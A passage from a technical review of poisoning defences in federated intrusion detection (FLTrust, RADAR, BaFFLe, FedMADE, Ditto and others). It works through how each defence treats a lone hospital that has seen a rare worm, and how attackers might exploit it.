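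Sameera K. M. and colleagues report gains of up to 70% in target-class recall and 1% to 14% in F1. These are differences in percentage points, and the largest come from comparisons with defences that had failed almost completely. For example, when the attackers flipped half of their labels for one class on CIC-Darknet2020, WeiDetect had a recall of 73.0% and every other defence had a recall of zero.

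WeiDetect's lead in F1 is much smaller against the best competitor. In the 15 tests on CIC-Darknet2020 in which attackers altered samples of a single class, that competitor was always FLAME, and WeiDetect led it by 0.01 to 6.6 points. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another rule had a higher F1 than WeiDetect in eight of the same 15 tests. WeiDetect's recall on the attacked class stayed above 90% in these tests, so its main advantage there is recall on that class rather than overall performance.

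These F1 scores must also give more weight to common classes. In one test on CIC-Darknet2020, multi-Krum had an F1 of 76.2% even though its recall on the attacked class had dropped to zero. If all four classes counted equally, its F1 could have been at most 75%. The server probably scores the sites' models in the same way, in which case a rare class will hardly affect which sites it keeps.

### Three worm flows among 10,000

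Suppose the server has 10,000 validation flows, and three of them come from the worm. The hospital's model catches all three, while an ordinary site's model misses them, which gives the hospital's model a lead of 0.03 percentage points in accuracy. But the hospital's model also misclassifies an extra 1% of the other 9,997 flows, or about 100, which lowers its accuracy by 1.00 point. The server therefore ranks it 0.97 points below a model that cannot detect the worm.

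More generally, let $p$ be the worm's share of the validation data, $r$ the gain in worm recall and $e$ the extra error rate on everything else. The hospital comes out ahead only if

$$pr>(1-p)e .$$

With $p=0.0003$ and $r=1$, $e$ must be below 0.03%, which is three extra errors in 10,000 flows. At $e=1\%$, the hospital would break even only if about 100 of the 10,000 flows came from the worm.

Chance alone can hide a gain of three flows. If two equally good models disagree on 200 of the flows, with one right and the other wrong each time, their totals will typically differ by about 14 flows. This also helps an attacker, because a model trained to miss the worm loses at most 0.03 points.

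An honest site could plausibly have an extra error rate of 1%. WeiDetect tests each site's model on its own, right after local training. A hospital in the middle of an outbreak has recently trained mostly on outbreak traffic, so its model may have become less accurate on other traffic. Averaging with the other sites' models might restore most of that accuracy, but the server ranks the sites before it averages. Comparing the combined model with and without the hospital's contribution would be fairer, and CELEST's server does this when a site complains.

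### FLTrust and a class that the server lacks

An earlier defence uses the server's data to check the direction of an update instead of its accuracy. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the operator collect a small "root dataset", typically of 100 examples, and label it by hand. In each round the server trains on these data as if it were a site and gets its own update, $\Delta_0$. Each site's trust score $t_i$ is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

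$$t_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\bigr),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

Suppose the hospital's update again has a part of size 3 for ordinary traffic and a part of size 4 for the worm. An attacker sends the same update with the worm part reversed, and eight ordinary sites send updates with no worm part. The trust scores depend on whether the root dataset includes the worm:

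| Root dataset | Ordinary site | Hospital | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worm traffic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary and worm traffic in the hospital's proportions | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the hospital's and the attacker's updates cancel out, and the model learns nothing about the worm. In the second, the server gives the hospital's update the most weight and ignores the attacker's. But if three flows in 10,000 come from the worm, 97% of random root datasets of 100 flows will contain no worm traffic.

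Even without an attacker, the model learns to recognise the worm more slowly if the server's data doesn't include it. If the tenth site is ordinary and the server's update has length 1, the model moves by 0.05 towards recognising the worm. It moved by 0.08 with a norm limit of 1 in the earlier example, and by 0.4 with plain averaging. Learning is slower still if the worm appears late in training. The model has by then learned the ordinary traffic, so nearly all of the hospital's update concerns the worm. The cosine similarity between the hospital's update and the server's therefore approaches zero, and so does the weight given to the hospital's update.

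In Cao and colleagues' tests on unevenly divided images of handwritten digits, FLTrust with a representative root dataset had an error rate of at most 6% under every attack, compared with 4% for plain averaging without an attack. When 80% of the root dataset's examples showed the same digit, FLTrust's error rate was 11% without an attack and 90% under the worst attack. When all the examples showed the same digit, the error rate was 80% even without an attack. *XFED* (2026) reports the same pattern on a different dataset, where more bias lowered accuracy without an attack and made attacks more harmful.

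The absence of one rare class is a subtler fault than bias towards one class, because it would barely affect the overall error rate. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) gives better evidence of harm to honest sites. In its tests, FLTrust had a detection accuracy of 0.80 when no site was malicious, so it misclassified a fifth of the honest sites as malicious. The paper also proposes SafeFL, in which the server generates synthetic validation data and evaluates each site's model by its loss on that data. The operator then doesn't have to collect validation data, but a server with no information about a new worm is unlikely to generate examples of it.

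A more tolerant test can keep more of the unusual sites. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for oilfield networks that accepts an update if it is at most 3.5 times as long as the server's own and its cosine similarity is above a threshold. The threshold can be negative so that honest sites with skewed data can pass. An update that concerns only the worm has a similarity of zero and would get in at full weight, whether it came from a hospital or an attacker. The length limit could still exclude the hospital late in training, when the server's own update has become short and the hospital's has not.

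In a test with ten sites and 15 classes of traffic, Aljumaily and colleagues found that multi-Krum systematically excluded atypical sites, while their own system did not if they chose the length limit well. Without attackers, their system's macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, was 0.708, against 0.706 for plain averaging. Backdoors passed its filter, and multi-Krum did better than their system by 0.052 against attackers who controlled 30% of the sites and knew the defence.

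Backdoors, like attacks on a rare class, are hard to catch because validation data lack the samples that would reveal them. Clean data contain no examples of the attacker's trigger. Tusar and Sazid tested FLTrust on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with ten sites, two of them malicious, and at least 1,024 trusted flows. FLTrust raised macro-F1 from 0.296 to 0.626, but a strong backdoor still worked on 93% of the attacker's inputs, compared with 95% under plain averaging. In a milder attack, they let their own defence test the sites' models on inputs carrying the attacker's exact trigger, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. No real server would have the trigger, but the result shows how much a validation test improves when it includes the right samples.

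### BRFID and the attacker's own accuracy

An attacker who trains on false labels may get a poor model, and Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) propose in *BRFID* to use this as a warning sign. They divided the CICIDS2017 traffic dataset among three sites. For each type of attack, 60% of the samples went to one main site and the rest were shared. Each site trained a random forest, a group of 100 decision trees that vote on whether a flow is an attack, and the server pooled all 300 trees into one forest. One site flipped some of its labels, and the other two were honest.

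| Labels flipped | Attacker's own accuracy | Accuracy of the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The pooled model barely changed because 200 trees from honest sites outvoted the attacker's 100. The attacker's own model got steadily worse, and Muallem and colleagues conclude that a server with a shared validation set could flag the site once it flips 40% of its labels. They did not build such a detector. They ran the experiment once and plan to repeat it with several random seeds and with federated averaging.

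The 84% accuracy in the last row is odd, because if a site reverses 60% of its labels at random, its model should learn the reversed labels and get most flows wrong. The figure would make more sense if the site had mainly relabelled attacks as benign. Attacks make up about a fifth of the traffic, so the model would then have missed roughly three-quarters of them.

The warning sign works only against a careless attacker. An attacker who flips only the labels of a worm that makes up 0.03% of the traffic lowers its model's accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. That is less than the 0.07-point difference among the three honest models in the run without an attack, though each of those was tested on its own site's data. An honest site could also trigger the warning if its training data lacked a common type of attack, but in this experiment every site received some of each type. Voting can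 also fail the hospital, because the 200 trees from sites that have never encountered the worm can outvote the hospital's 100 correct ones.

### Would scoring each class separately help?

Suppose the server averages recall over classes instead of flows, and the 10,000 flows fall into ten classes, nine common ones and the worm. Catching the worm raises the hospital's average recall by 10 points, and an extra 1% of errors in the other nine classes lowers it by 0.9 points. The hospital then leads by 9.1 points instead of trailing by 0.97.

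Averages of this kind also reveal failures that don't show up in accuracy. *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN* (2026) reports a detector for mobile networks with an accuracy of 94.89% but a macro-F1 of only 81.09%, largely because the detector did badly on one minority class.

But three samples are too few for a reliable score. A model that catches only 37% of worm flows will catch all three about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%, the server needs 29 worm samples with no misses. At three per 10,000, it would have to label about 97,000 random flows to collect them, so someone would have to add worm samples on purpose.

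Even public datasets contain few samples of some attacks. *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (2026) reports 174 worm samples in UNSW-NB15, a common benchmark, and setting aside 29 for validation would use a sixth of them. In the related dataset that Tusar and Sazid used, the worm class had five samples, and no method they tried could learn it.

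The server must also distinguish gains in accuracy from losses. *BaFFLe* (2020) describes a test that measures how much the error rate for each class changes from one global model to the next and rejects the new model if these changes look unusual compared with recent rounds. Either the server or the sites can run it. If the hospital's update cut the error rate on worm traffic from 100% to 20%, the test could reject the new model because the improvement was unusually large. A rule that counted only increases in error would avoid this.

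*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) uses a few server samples from every class to estimate each site's mix of classes. If sites differ only in this mix, each honest update is close to a weighted average of the updates that the individual classes would produce. The server drops sites whose estimated mix is impossible, such as one with a strongly negative share of some class. It keeps a site with only worm traffic because that mix is possible.

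Their guarantee, however, holds only if every class is still represented among the honest sites after any $f$ of them are removed, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server is meant to withstand. If $k$ honest sites have the worm, this requires $f<k$, the same limit that applied to robust rules without validation data.

For a new worm, the samples would have to come from the hospital. The server can't accept them unchecked, because an attacker could submit harmless traffic labelled as a worm, or the reverse. An analyst would need to examine the samples or run the suspicious file in isolation. The operator could then also train on the samples directly, so the other sites would no longer depend on the hospital's update for their first warning.

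## RADAR, in which sites test one another's models

A new worm will appear in the traffic of the first hospital it hits, but rarely in the server's validation data. RADAR, a defence that Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues in France and Luxembourg presented in 2024, therefore has the sites test one another's models. *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée* describes how every site scores every other site's model on its own traffic. The server uses these scores to sort the sites into groups, builds a separate model for each group, and gives more weight to the sites that their peers rate highly. An unusual model can keep its influence if it works well on other sites' traffic.

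Busnel and Lavaur think this avoids the main problem with server-side tests, which is that nobody can build a representative dataset without knowing what the sites' data look like.

### How RADAR groups and weights the sites

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Every site trains the current model on its own data and sends the result to the server.
2. The server sends all the models to all the sites. Site $i$ runs site $j$'s model on its own labelled test data and returns a score $M_{ij}$, such as the model's accuracy.
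3. The server arranges the scores in a table. Row $i$ contains the scores that site $i$ gave, and column $j$ the scores that site $j$'s model received. The server then measures the cosine similarity between each pair of rows, to find out which sites have similar opinions.
4. It starts with every site in a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups, until even the closest two are farther apart than a threshold. The threshold depends on the average distance at the start.
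5. Within each group, it works out each site's reputation from the scores that the site's model received, and averages the models with the reputations as weights.

Suppose a federation consists of two banks, two factories and a hospital, whose traffic differs widely. Each site tests the models on its own traffic, and the table shows the share that each model classified correctly.

| Tester | Bank 1's model | Bank 2's model | Factory 1's model | Factory 2's model | Hospital's model |
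|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bank 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Factory 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Factory 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The cosine distance between the two banks' rows is 0.005, as is that between the two factories' rows. A bank and a factory are 0.41 apart, and the hospital is 0.38 from every other site. The average over all ten pairs is 0.31. If the server uses this average as its threshold, it merges the two banks and the two factories, then stops, leaving the hospital in its own group.

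Lavaur and colleagues tested the grouping step before building the rest of the system. They gave ten sites data from four datasets and trained for ten rounds. The groups largely matched the datasets, although the match varied from round to round.

### Results on four kinds of network

Busnel and colleagues tested the full system on four public intrusion datasets: CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. Each dataset represented one kind of network, and a group of sites shared it. Malicious sites gave their training data false labels, either for one class (a targeted attack) or for all classes (an untargeted one).

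For targeted attacks, the attack success rate is the share of the attacked class that the detector misses. For untargeted attacks, it is one minus the accuracy. Each cell below gives the mean accuracy followed by the attack success rate, both in percent. In the last column, the server was given information on which dataset each site used and ran FedAvg separately for each dataset.

| Attack | RADAR | FoolsGold | FedAvg | FedAvg with ideal groups |
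|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.07 / 0.00 | 55.04 / 5.17 | 79.49 / 5.10 | 99.24 / 0.09 |
| Targeted, one attacker | 99.06 / 0.00 | 60.51 / 93.82 | 77.38 / 6.73 | 99.22 / 0.45 |
| Targeted, colluding minority | 98.96 / 0.00 | 54.64 / 2.97 | 78.48 / 9.99 | 98.33 / 53.40 |
| Targeted, colluding majority | 98.28 / 73.39 | 85.10 / 8.10 | 79.40 / 17.65 | 98.22 / 59.36 |
| Untargeted, one attacker | 98.96 / 0.08 | 49.56 / 99.89 | 78.38 / 54.70 | 99.22 / 0.12 |
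| Untargeted, colluding minority | 98.98 / 0.10 | 49.67 / 0.04 | 72.47 / 44.53 | 97.69 / 6.26 |
| Untargeted, colluding majority | 98.96 / 0.08 | 69.09 / 38.98 | 81.87 / 59.49 | 75.66 / 94.36 |

When nobody attacks, RADAR's lead over FedAvg comes from keeping different kinds of network apart, since FedAvg with ideal groups does slightly better than RADAR. FoolsGold does badly because it penalises the similar updates that sites on the same kind of network send, and so gives a lone attacker more weight than any other site.

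The rows with one attacker are weak evidence for RADAR's reputation system, because ideal grouping without reputation also keeps the attack's success rate below 0.5%. The colluding minority is a better test, because its targeted attack succeeded 53.40% of the time against ideal grouping and never against RADAR.

RADAR fails when targeted attackers make up the majority of a group. Their models work normally on every class except one, so the server leaves them in the same group as the honest sites, and the reputation system is designed to favor the majority. In this case, the detector missed 73.39% of the attacked class under RADAR, but only 8.10% under FoolsGold, which is designed to detect colluding attackers. RADAR's mean accuracy was still 98.28%, so the attack would have been hard to notice from that figure alone.

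The attack success rates do not seem to cover the same sites as the accuracies. Without an attack, FoolsGold has a mean accuracy of 55.04% but an untargeted success rate of 0.39%, which should mean an accuracy of 99.61%. The success rate probably covers only the kind of network under attack. FedAvg's untargeted success rate is 33.30% even without an attacker, so the attack accounts for only part of the 54.70% in the table.

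### If only one site has seen the worm

Busnel and colleagues do not report a run in which an honest site was the only one of its kind. The closest case is the untargeted attacks, where the server put the attackers in groups of their own and the attack success rate never rose above 0.10%. The server would presumably also isolate an honest site with equally unusual scores. That site would not be harmed, since it would keep its own model and what the model had learned about the worm, but the other sites would get no warning.

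Even a slightly unusual site can be separated this way. Busnel and colleagues note that differing scores for a single model can be enough to separate two sites. Suppose nine of ten sites give identical scores and the hospital's row is at a distance $d$ from theirs. Nine of the 45 pairs of sites are then $d$ apart and the other 36 are at distance zero, so the average distance is $9d/45=d/5$. If the server uses the average as its threshold, it will separate the hospital however small $d$ is.

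If the worm infects a second site, that site's scores will start to resemble the hospital's, and the server may put the two in the same group, which lets the second site benefit from the hospital's training. But the second site's scores can't change until it has correctly labeled worm traffic of its own. The eight sites that haven't been infected can't tell that the hospital's model is better than theirs, because they have no worm traffic to test it on.

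The hospital's warning can spread further in a more varied federation. Suppose the hospital is one of a group of similar hospitals in a federation that also includes banks and factories, which makes the average distance large. If worm traffic makes up 5% of the hospital's test data and the other hospitals' models miss all of it, the hospital's scores for those models fall from about 0.98 to 0.93. This moves its row by less than 0.001 in cosine distance, so the hospital stays in the group. As long as its model still works on the other hospitals' traffic, it keeps close to its normal weight and the other hospitals learn about the worm, but the banks and factories do not, even if the worm could infect them too.

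For larger federations, Lavaur and colleagues sketched a different way of grouping sites, based on the main directions in which their updates vary. If a site fits none of the groups, the server could treat it as an outlier or add another group, on the assumption that there are too few. The researchers had not yet built or tested this method.

### Dishonest scores

A malicious site can also lie about the models it tests. If its scores are absurd, its row will look unusual and the server will probably put it in a separate group, so subtle lies work better. Suppose a group has three honest sites and two attackers. The honest sites give one another 0.98 and give the attackers 0.95. The attackers give the honest sites 0.90 and each other 1. On a plain average of the scores received, each attacker gets 0.96 and each honest site gets 0.94.

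RADAR counters this by giving less weight to scores that differ from those of the rest of the group. If the attackers' scores count a fifth as much as the others, the averages become 0.97 for the honest sites and 0.95 for the attackers. With three attackers and two honest sites, however, the honest sites' scores are the ones that differ, so they get less weight. If they count a fifth as much, the averages are 0.99 for the attackers and 0.90 for the honest sites.

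The same rule can cause RADAR to discount a correct score from the hospital. Suppose an attacker trains its model to classify the worm as harmless. Most sites have no worm traffic, so they give the model a normal score. Only the hospital has the evidence to give it a low score, and RADAR discounts that score as if the hospital were lying, because no other site agrees.

Attackers may also be able to choose their group, because the server sorts sites by the scores they report. An attacker receives all the models and could guess how the hospital would rate them. If two attackers report scores like the hospital's and join its group, they outnumber it there.

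### Cost and exposure

With $n$ sites, each round takes about $n^2$ tests, or 100 for ten sites and a million for a thousand. Busnel and colleagues consider this acceptable for a small federation of organisations with plenty of computing power. Lavaur and colleagues had already conceded that the approach would not work for detectors on individual computers, because there would be far more sites.

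Sending every model to every site can also leak information about the data each model was trained on. Busnel and colleagues suggest limiting this leakage with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, or with differential privacy. In a security federation, a malicious member could also run its malware against each organisation's detector to find which ones miss it. It could also study the model from the one hospital that recognises the worm. The mimic attack, in which attackers copy an honest site's update, needs this kind of access.

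An earlier design needs far fewer tests. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages small batches of updates into "sub-models" and sends each one to a few sites to test. In the experiments, 50 sites trained in each round, and the server made 10 sub-models and sent each to 3 sites. That makes 30 tests and 110 MB of traffic with one of the image networks. If each of the 50 sites tested every other site's model, there would be 2,450 tests and about 9 GB of traffic. Averaging also makes it harder for testers to learn about any one site, and the server can add noise for further protection.

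Testers report only whether a sub-model classifies each class correctly, so a dishonest tester cannot outweigh the others with an extreme score. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, with three testers, one negative report halves a sub-model's weight and two reduce it to zero. In a test with one poisoned sub-model among ten, halving its weight cut the attack's success rate to about 15%.

Zhao and colleagues assume, however, that several sites hold each class. Before each round, the sites tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and the server picks testers with suitable data. This breaks down when only one hospital has the worm:

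- No other site can test whether the hospital's update helps to detect the worm, and the hospital may not test a sub-model that contains its own update.
- The server makes only as many sub-models as there are sites with the scarcest class. If only one site has it, all the updates go into a single sub-model, and the server can no longer separate good updates from bad ones.
- An attacker can claim to have worm traffic and so be chosen to judge the hospital's update.

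### BaFFLe puts the shared model to a vote

*BaFFLe* tests for unusual changes in each class's error rate, either on the server or at the sites. It further reduces the sites' work and exposure, because they test only the new global model and never see one another's updates. The server can also use secure aggregation. In each round, the server picks a random set of sites, and each site tests the new model on its own data and votes on whether the errors look suspicious. If at least $q$ sites vote against the model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

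The quorum $q$ has to allow for liars as well as for honest sites whose data are too limited to judge the model. Let $n$ be the number of voters and $n_M$ the number of malicious ones, and let $\rho$ be the share of honest voters who can judge correctly. Then $q$ must satisfy

$$n_M+(1-\rho)(n-n_M)<q\le\rho(n-n_M).$$

The left side counts the votes that could be wrong, and the right side counts the honest votes that will be right. With ten voters, two liars and $\rho=0.75$, four votes could be wrong and six will be right, so the quorum should be five or six. But if the attack concerns a worm that only one of the eight honest voters has seen, $\rho$ may be as low as 1/8. The condition then requires $q$ to be above 9 and at most 1, which is impossible.

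Voting does solve one problem for the hospital. The per-class test can mistake a sudden improvement on the worm for an attack, but only sites with worm traffic would notice the change, and one or two votes cannot block the model. For the same reason, the hospital cannot block a model that an attacker has taught to ignore the worm. The hospital also may not get a vote in every round. In one of *BaFFLe*'s experiments, the server picked 10 of the 100 sites to vote in each round, so each site voted about a tenth of the time.

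That experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With a quorum of five, and each model compared with the last 20 or so accepted models, the sites' votes caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest models. The server testing alone also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of honest models. This is good evidence that the sites' varied data make the test more reliable. The number of earlier models in the comparison also matters. On a collection of handwritten characters, a comparison with only about ten missed every attack.

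None of the voters had examples of the inputs the attacker targeted. They caught the attacks because the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary images. An attacker who altered only the model's response to a rare worm might leave no such trace.

A wrongful rejection also does more harm here than in RADAR, because the server discards every site's contribution to that round. *BaFFLe* warns that wrongful rejections may be frequent early in training, when honest updates still change the error rates sharply, and that they can delay learning. A new worm could cause a similar change in error rates much later.

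### Judging a site by its history

RADAR's reputation scores also take earlier rounds into account, but the influence of old scores decays exponentially. Busnel and colleagues tracked this in a group of three honest sites and two attackers. In one run, the attackers stopped poisoning in round 3 and gradually regained their weight. In another, they behaved well at first, then poisoned more and more of their data, and their weight fell quickly. A good record therefore did not protect them for long, though in this case their peers had traffic of the class under attack and could see the damage.

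*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives a formula that shows how slowly such a system can react. For each site it keeps a count of good outcomes, $\alpha$, and a count of bad ones, $\beta$, both starting at 1. After every round it multiplies both counts by 0.95 and adds 1 to the appropriate one. The site's reputation is

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

so a newcomer starts at 0.5.

A hospital with a long and perfect record has an $\alpha$ of about 20, a $\beta$ of about 0 and a reputation close to 1. If its peers start to rate its updates as bad because of the worm, its reputation after $k$ bad rounds is $0.95^k$, which falls below 0.5 after 14 rounds. That is seven hours with CELEST's half-hour rounds, but more than three months with weekly ones. The hospital can still get its warning across during this time, but an attacker with the same record would have just as long to do damage. If the ratings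 turn good again, the hospital needs another 32 rounds to get back to 0.9.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* assumes in its mathematical argument that honest sites earn good outcomes more often than Byzantine ones. That may not hold for a hospital in the middle of a worm outbreak, because its peers can measure any harm to its model's performance on ordinary traffic but not the model's improvement at detecting the worm. A careful attacker's model, meanwhile, may perform well on everything the peers can test.

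Some systems compare a site with its own past instead. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) bases part of a site's reputation on how consistent its updates are over time and part on how far they lie from the others. This could help a factory whose traffic has always been strange, since its updates would be consistent, but not the hospital, whose update suddenly differs from its earlier ones and from everyone else's. FLTracer, which looks for abrupt changes in a site's behaviour between rounds, has the same weakness. Its designers accept that it will lose honest sites whose data change abruptly, and a new intrusion causes this kind of change.

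Reputation works better when those judging the models can recognise bad behaviour. *SeCTIS* (2024), a system for sharing threat information, excludes models with low reputations. In tests where 10% to 30% of participants were Byzantine, the Byzantine participants had lower reputations than the honest ones, and one participant's score changed depending on whether it was misbehaving at the time.

A site's history is also of little use if sites can change their names. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, propose a reputation-based defence for 5G and edge networks, where they expect some attackers to join under many false identities. Any such system needs an initial level of trust for newcomers. Under the formula above, an attacker who abandons a ruined identity and rejoins starts at 0.5, so the server would trust it slightly more than the hospital, which stands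 at 0.49 after 14 bad rounds.

*Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025), which concerns models that predict patients' outcomes, uses a test that would make the hospital's bad rounds less likely. Each site measures how much its own predictions improve when it adds a peer's update. Like CELEST's comparison of the shared model with and without a site, this is fairer to the hospital than testing its model alone. But a site without worm traffic would still find no benefit in the hospital's update.

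The hospital could also keep its good reputation on ordinary traffic if the server scored ordinary traffic and the new worm separately. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* tracks a separate reputation for each domain, such as images or language, and a security federation could track one for each type of attack. The hospital and an attacker would then both start with a reputation of 0.5 for the new worm.

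## FedMADE and personalised models, which try to keep rare-attack knowledge

FedMADE was designed around rare attacks, whereas most poisoning defences are designed around the attacker and checked later, if at all, for their effect on rare-attack detection. Its server gives extra weight to sites whose models recognise attacks that other models miss, so a hospital's knowledge of a new worm can reach sites that have never seen it. Ditto and other personalised systems let each site keep its own model, so the hospital retains that knowledge even if the server ignores its updates.

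### How FedMADE sets the weights

Sun, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *FedMADE*, describe a server that takes four steps in each round:

1. It runs every site's model on ten labelled samples of each class and averages the resulting probabilities. This gives a "class probability matrix", in which each row shows how the model divides its probability among the possible answers for one true class. A perfect model would produce the identity matrix $I$, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
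2. It groups the matrices with DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FedSecure also uses, so that sites whose models make similar mistakes end up together.
3. It averages the matrices in each group $k$ to get $P_k$, and looks for non-negative group weights $\alpha_k$ that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to perfection: $$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\Bigl\lVert\sum_k\alpha_kP_k-I\Bigr\rVert_2 .$$
4. It divides each group's weight equally among the group's sites, rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages the models.

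Suppose a detector has three classes: benign traffic, an older attack and the worm. Nine ordinary sites get the first two right but call the worm benign. The hospital recognises benign traffic and the worm, but has trained on so much outbreak traffic that it now calls the older attack benign. With the classes in that order, the two matrices are

$$P_{\text{ordinary}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\text{hospital}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

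If the server minimises the sum of the squared differences, each group gets a weight of one half. The hospital supplies 50% of the new model, and each ordinary site supplies 5.6%. If one of those nine sites were an attacker teaching the model that the worm is harmless, it would also get only 5.6%. A second hospital with the same worm would share the 50% with the first, whereas FoolsGold would have given both little or no weight because of their similarity.

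The example treats the hospital as a group of one. DBSCAN can also leave a lone site ungrouped, and the published algorithm does not specify what the server should do in that case.

The hospital's advantage also depends on the server's ten worm samples. Without them, the matrices have no row for the worm, and the ordinary models classify all the remaining samples correctly. The best weights are then 1 for the ordinary group and 0 for the hospital, so FedMADE would exclude the one site it should reward.

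### Rare attacks on 63 devices

Sun and colleagues tested FedMADE on CICIoT2023, which contains traffic from a network of real Internet of Things devices. The dataset lists the victims of each attack, so they made each of the 63 victims a site and gave it traffic from the attacks that had hit it. This is more realistic than dividing the records by a random formula. Flooding attacks reached nearly every device, while web-based attacks reached only three and password guessing only five. These two rare classes make up 0.08% of the traffic. The team quadrupled the training samples for both classes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic samples by interpolating between real ones.

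The baselines were FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. FedProx penalises local training that strays far from the global model, and SCAFFOLD corrects for the direction each site tends to drift. When all devices took part in every round, these methods recognised at most 13.8% of either rare class, and often none. FedMADE recognised 58.5% to 69.5% of web-based attacks and 47.1% to 51.4% of password guessing, depending on the type of neural network.

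FedMADE's reported gain of "up to 71.07%" comes from runs in which half the devices took part in each round. The figure is FedMADE's accuracy on a rare class, so the gain is in percentage points over a baseline accuracy near zero.

Accuracy on benign traffic and network scans fell slightly, which could still matter because the test set has about 220,000 benign flows and only 5,000 web-based attacks. If the detector mistook 1% of the benign flows for web-based attacks, it would raise about 2,200 false alarms alongside 3,500 correct ones.

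When half the devices took part, accuracy on web-based attacks dropped to zero in some rounds. A random draw of 31 devices misses all three victims about one time in eight, and the model then loses what it had learned from them. The server therefore tested each new global model on validation data and kept the best one so far. This works for an attack the server has samples of, but it could not identify a model that should be kept because it had learned to detect a new worm.

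### Can an attacker earn the extra weight?

In the poisoning tests, 5% to 40% of devices (about 3 to 25) were compromised and relabelled attacks as benign or benign traffic as attacks. With 35% compromised, FedAvg's accuracy on attack traffic fell to 94.44% when attacks were relabelled as benign, and its accuracy on benign traffic fell to 23.22% when benign traffic was relabelled as attacks. FedMADE kept both above 98%. In another test, 5% of the devices also multiplied their model's parameters by 5 to 40, and FedMADE again performed better.

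This is good evidence that FedMADE works against crude attackers, whose models make obvious mistakes on the server's samples. But Sun and colleagues compared FedMADE only with FedAvg, which has no defence. They also scored predictions only as "attack" or "benign", so the rare classes barely affected the results, and none of the attackers they tested tried to look valuable.

An attacker cannot gain extra weight in FedMADE just by claiming to hold a rare attack, because its model has to correctly classify the server's samples. But it could train on real samples of the worm, perhaps obtained by infecting its own machine, and add a backdoor for some other traffic, which the server's clean samples would not reveal. In the ten-site example, if no honest site had the worm, this attacker would supply 50% of the new model instead of 10%. If the hospital were also present, the two would supply 25%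 each.

Scaling could help such an attacker too. In a network with the common ReLU activation, scaling up all the parameters by the same factor pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The predicted classes stay mostly the same, though the bias terms can change some of them. A correct but scaled-up model can therefore look closer to perfect than an honest one. The poisoning test did not cover this case, because its devices scaled models that were already wrong.

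Rewarding rarity is generally risky because few sites can contradict the one that gets the reward. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested a related method, which gives more weight to sites where the shared model does badly, on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Without attackers, the method did slightly better than plain averaging (80.9% against 80.4%). When 20% of the sites trained on random labels, it fell to 63.6%, while averaging fell only to 77.3%. The random labels caused high losses at the poisoned sites, so the method gave them more weight.

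To stop false claims, the server needs more than ten samples of the rare attack, verified by someone other than the claimant. A model that gets ten out of ten right could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence. Verified samples don't stop an attacker who really can recognise the worm, so the server should also limit the magnitude of each update and the weight of any one site, although those limits would slow the hospital's warning too.

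### Ditto gives each site its own model

Ditto avoids the need to decide who deserves extra weight. Each site takes part in ordinary federated training and also trains a personal model that never leaves the site. If $F_k$ is the loss on site $k$'s data and $w^\star$ is the global model, the personal model $v_k$ minimises

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w^\star\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the global model. At $\lambda=0$ the site trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows its model approaches the global one. In each round the site trains a copy of the global model and sends the update as usual. It then adjusts its personal model by steps of

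$$v_k\leftarrow v_k-\eta\bigl(\nabla F_k(v_k)+\lambda(v_k-w^t)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $w^t$ is the current global model.

Suppose the hospital's loss for the worm parameter is $(v-10)^2/2$, so a value of 10 fits its own data best. If the global value is $w$, the personal model's value settles at $(10+\lambda w)/(1+\lambda)$. The table gives the personal value when the server has ignored the worm ($w=0$) and when an attacker has poisoned the parameter ($w=-10$). The last column is for an older attack, where the right value is also 10. The other sites have learned it correctly, but the hospital has only a few misleading samples, which a value of 2 fits best.

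| $\lambda$ | Worm, ignored by the server | Worm, poisoned | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
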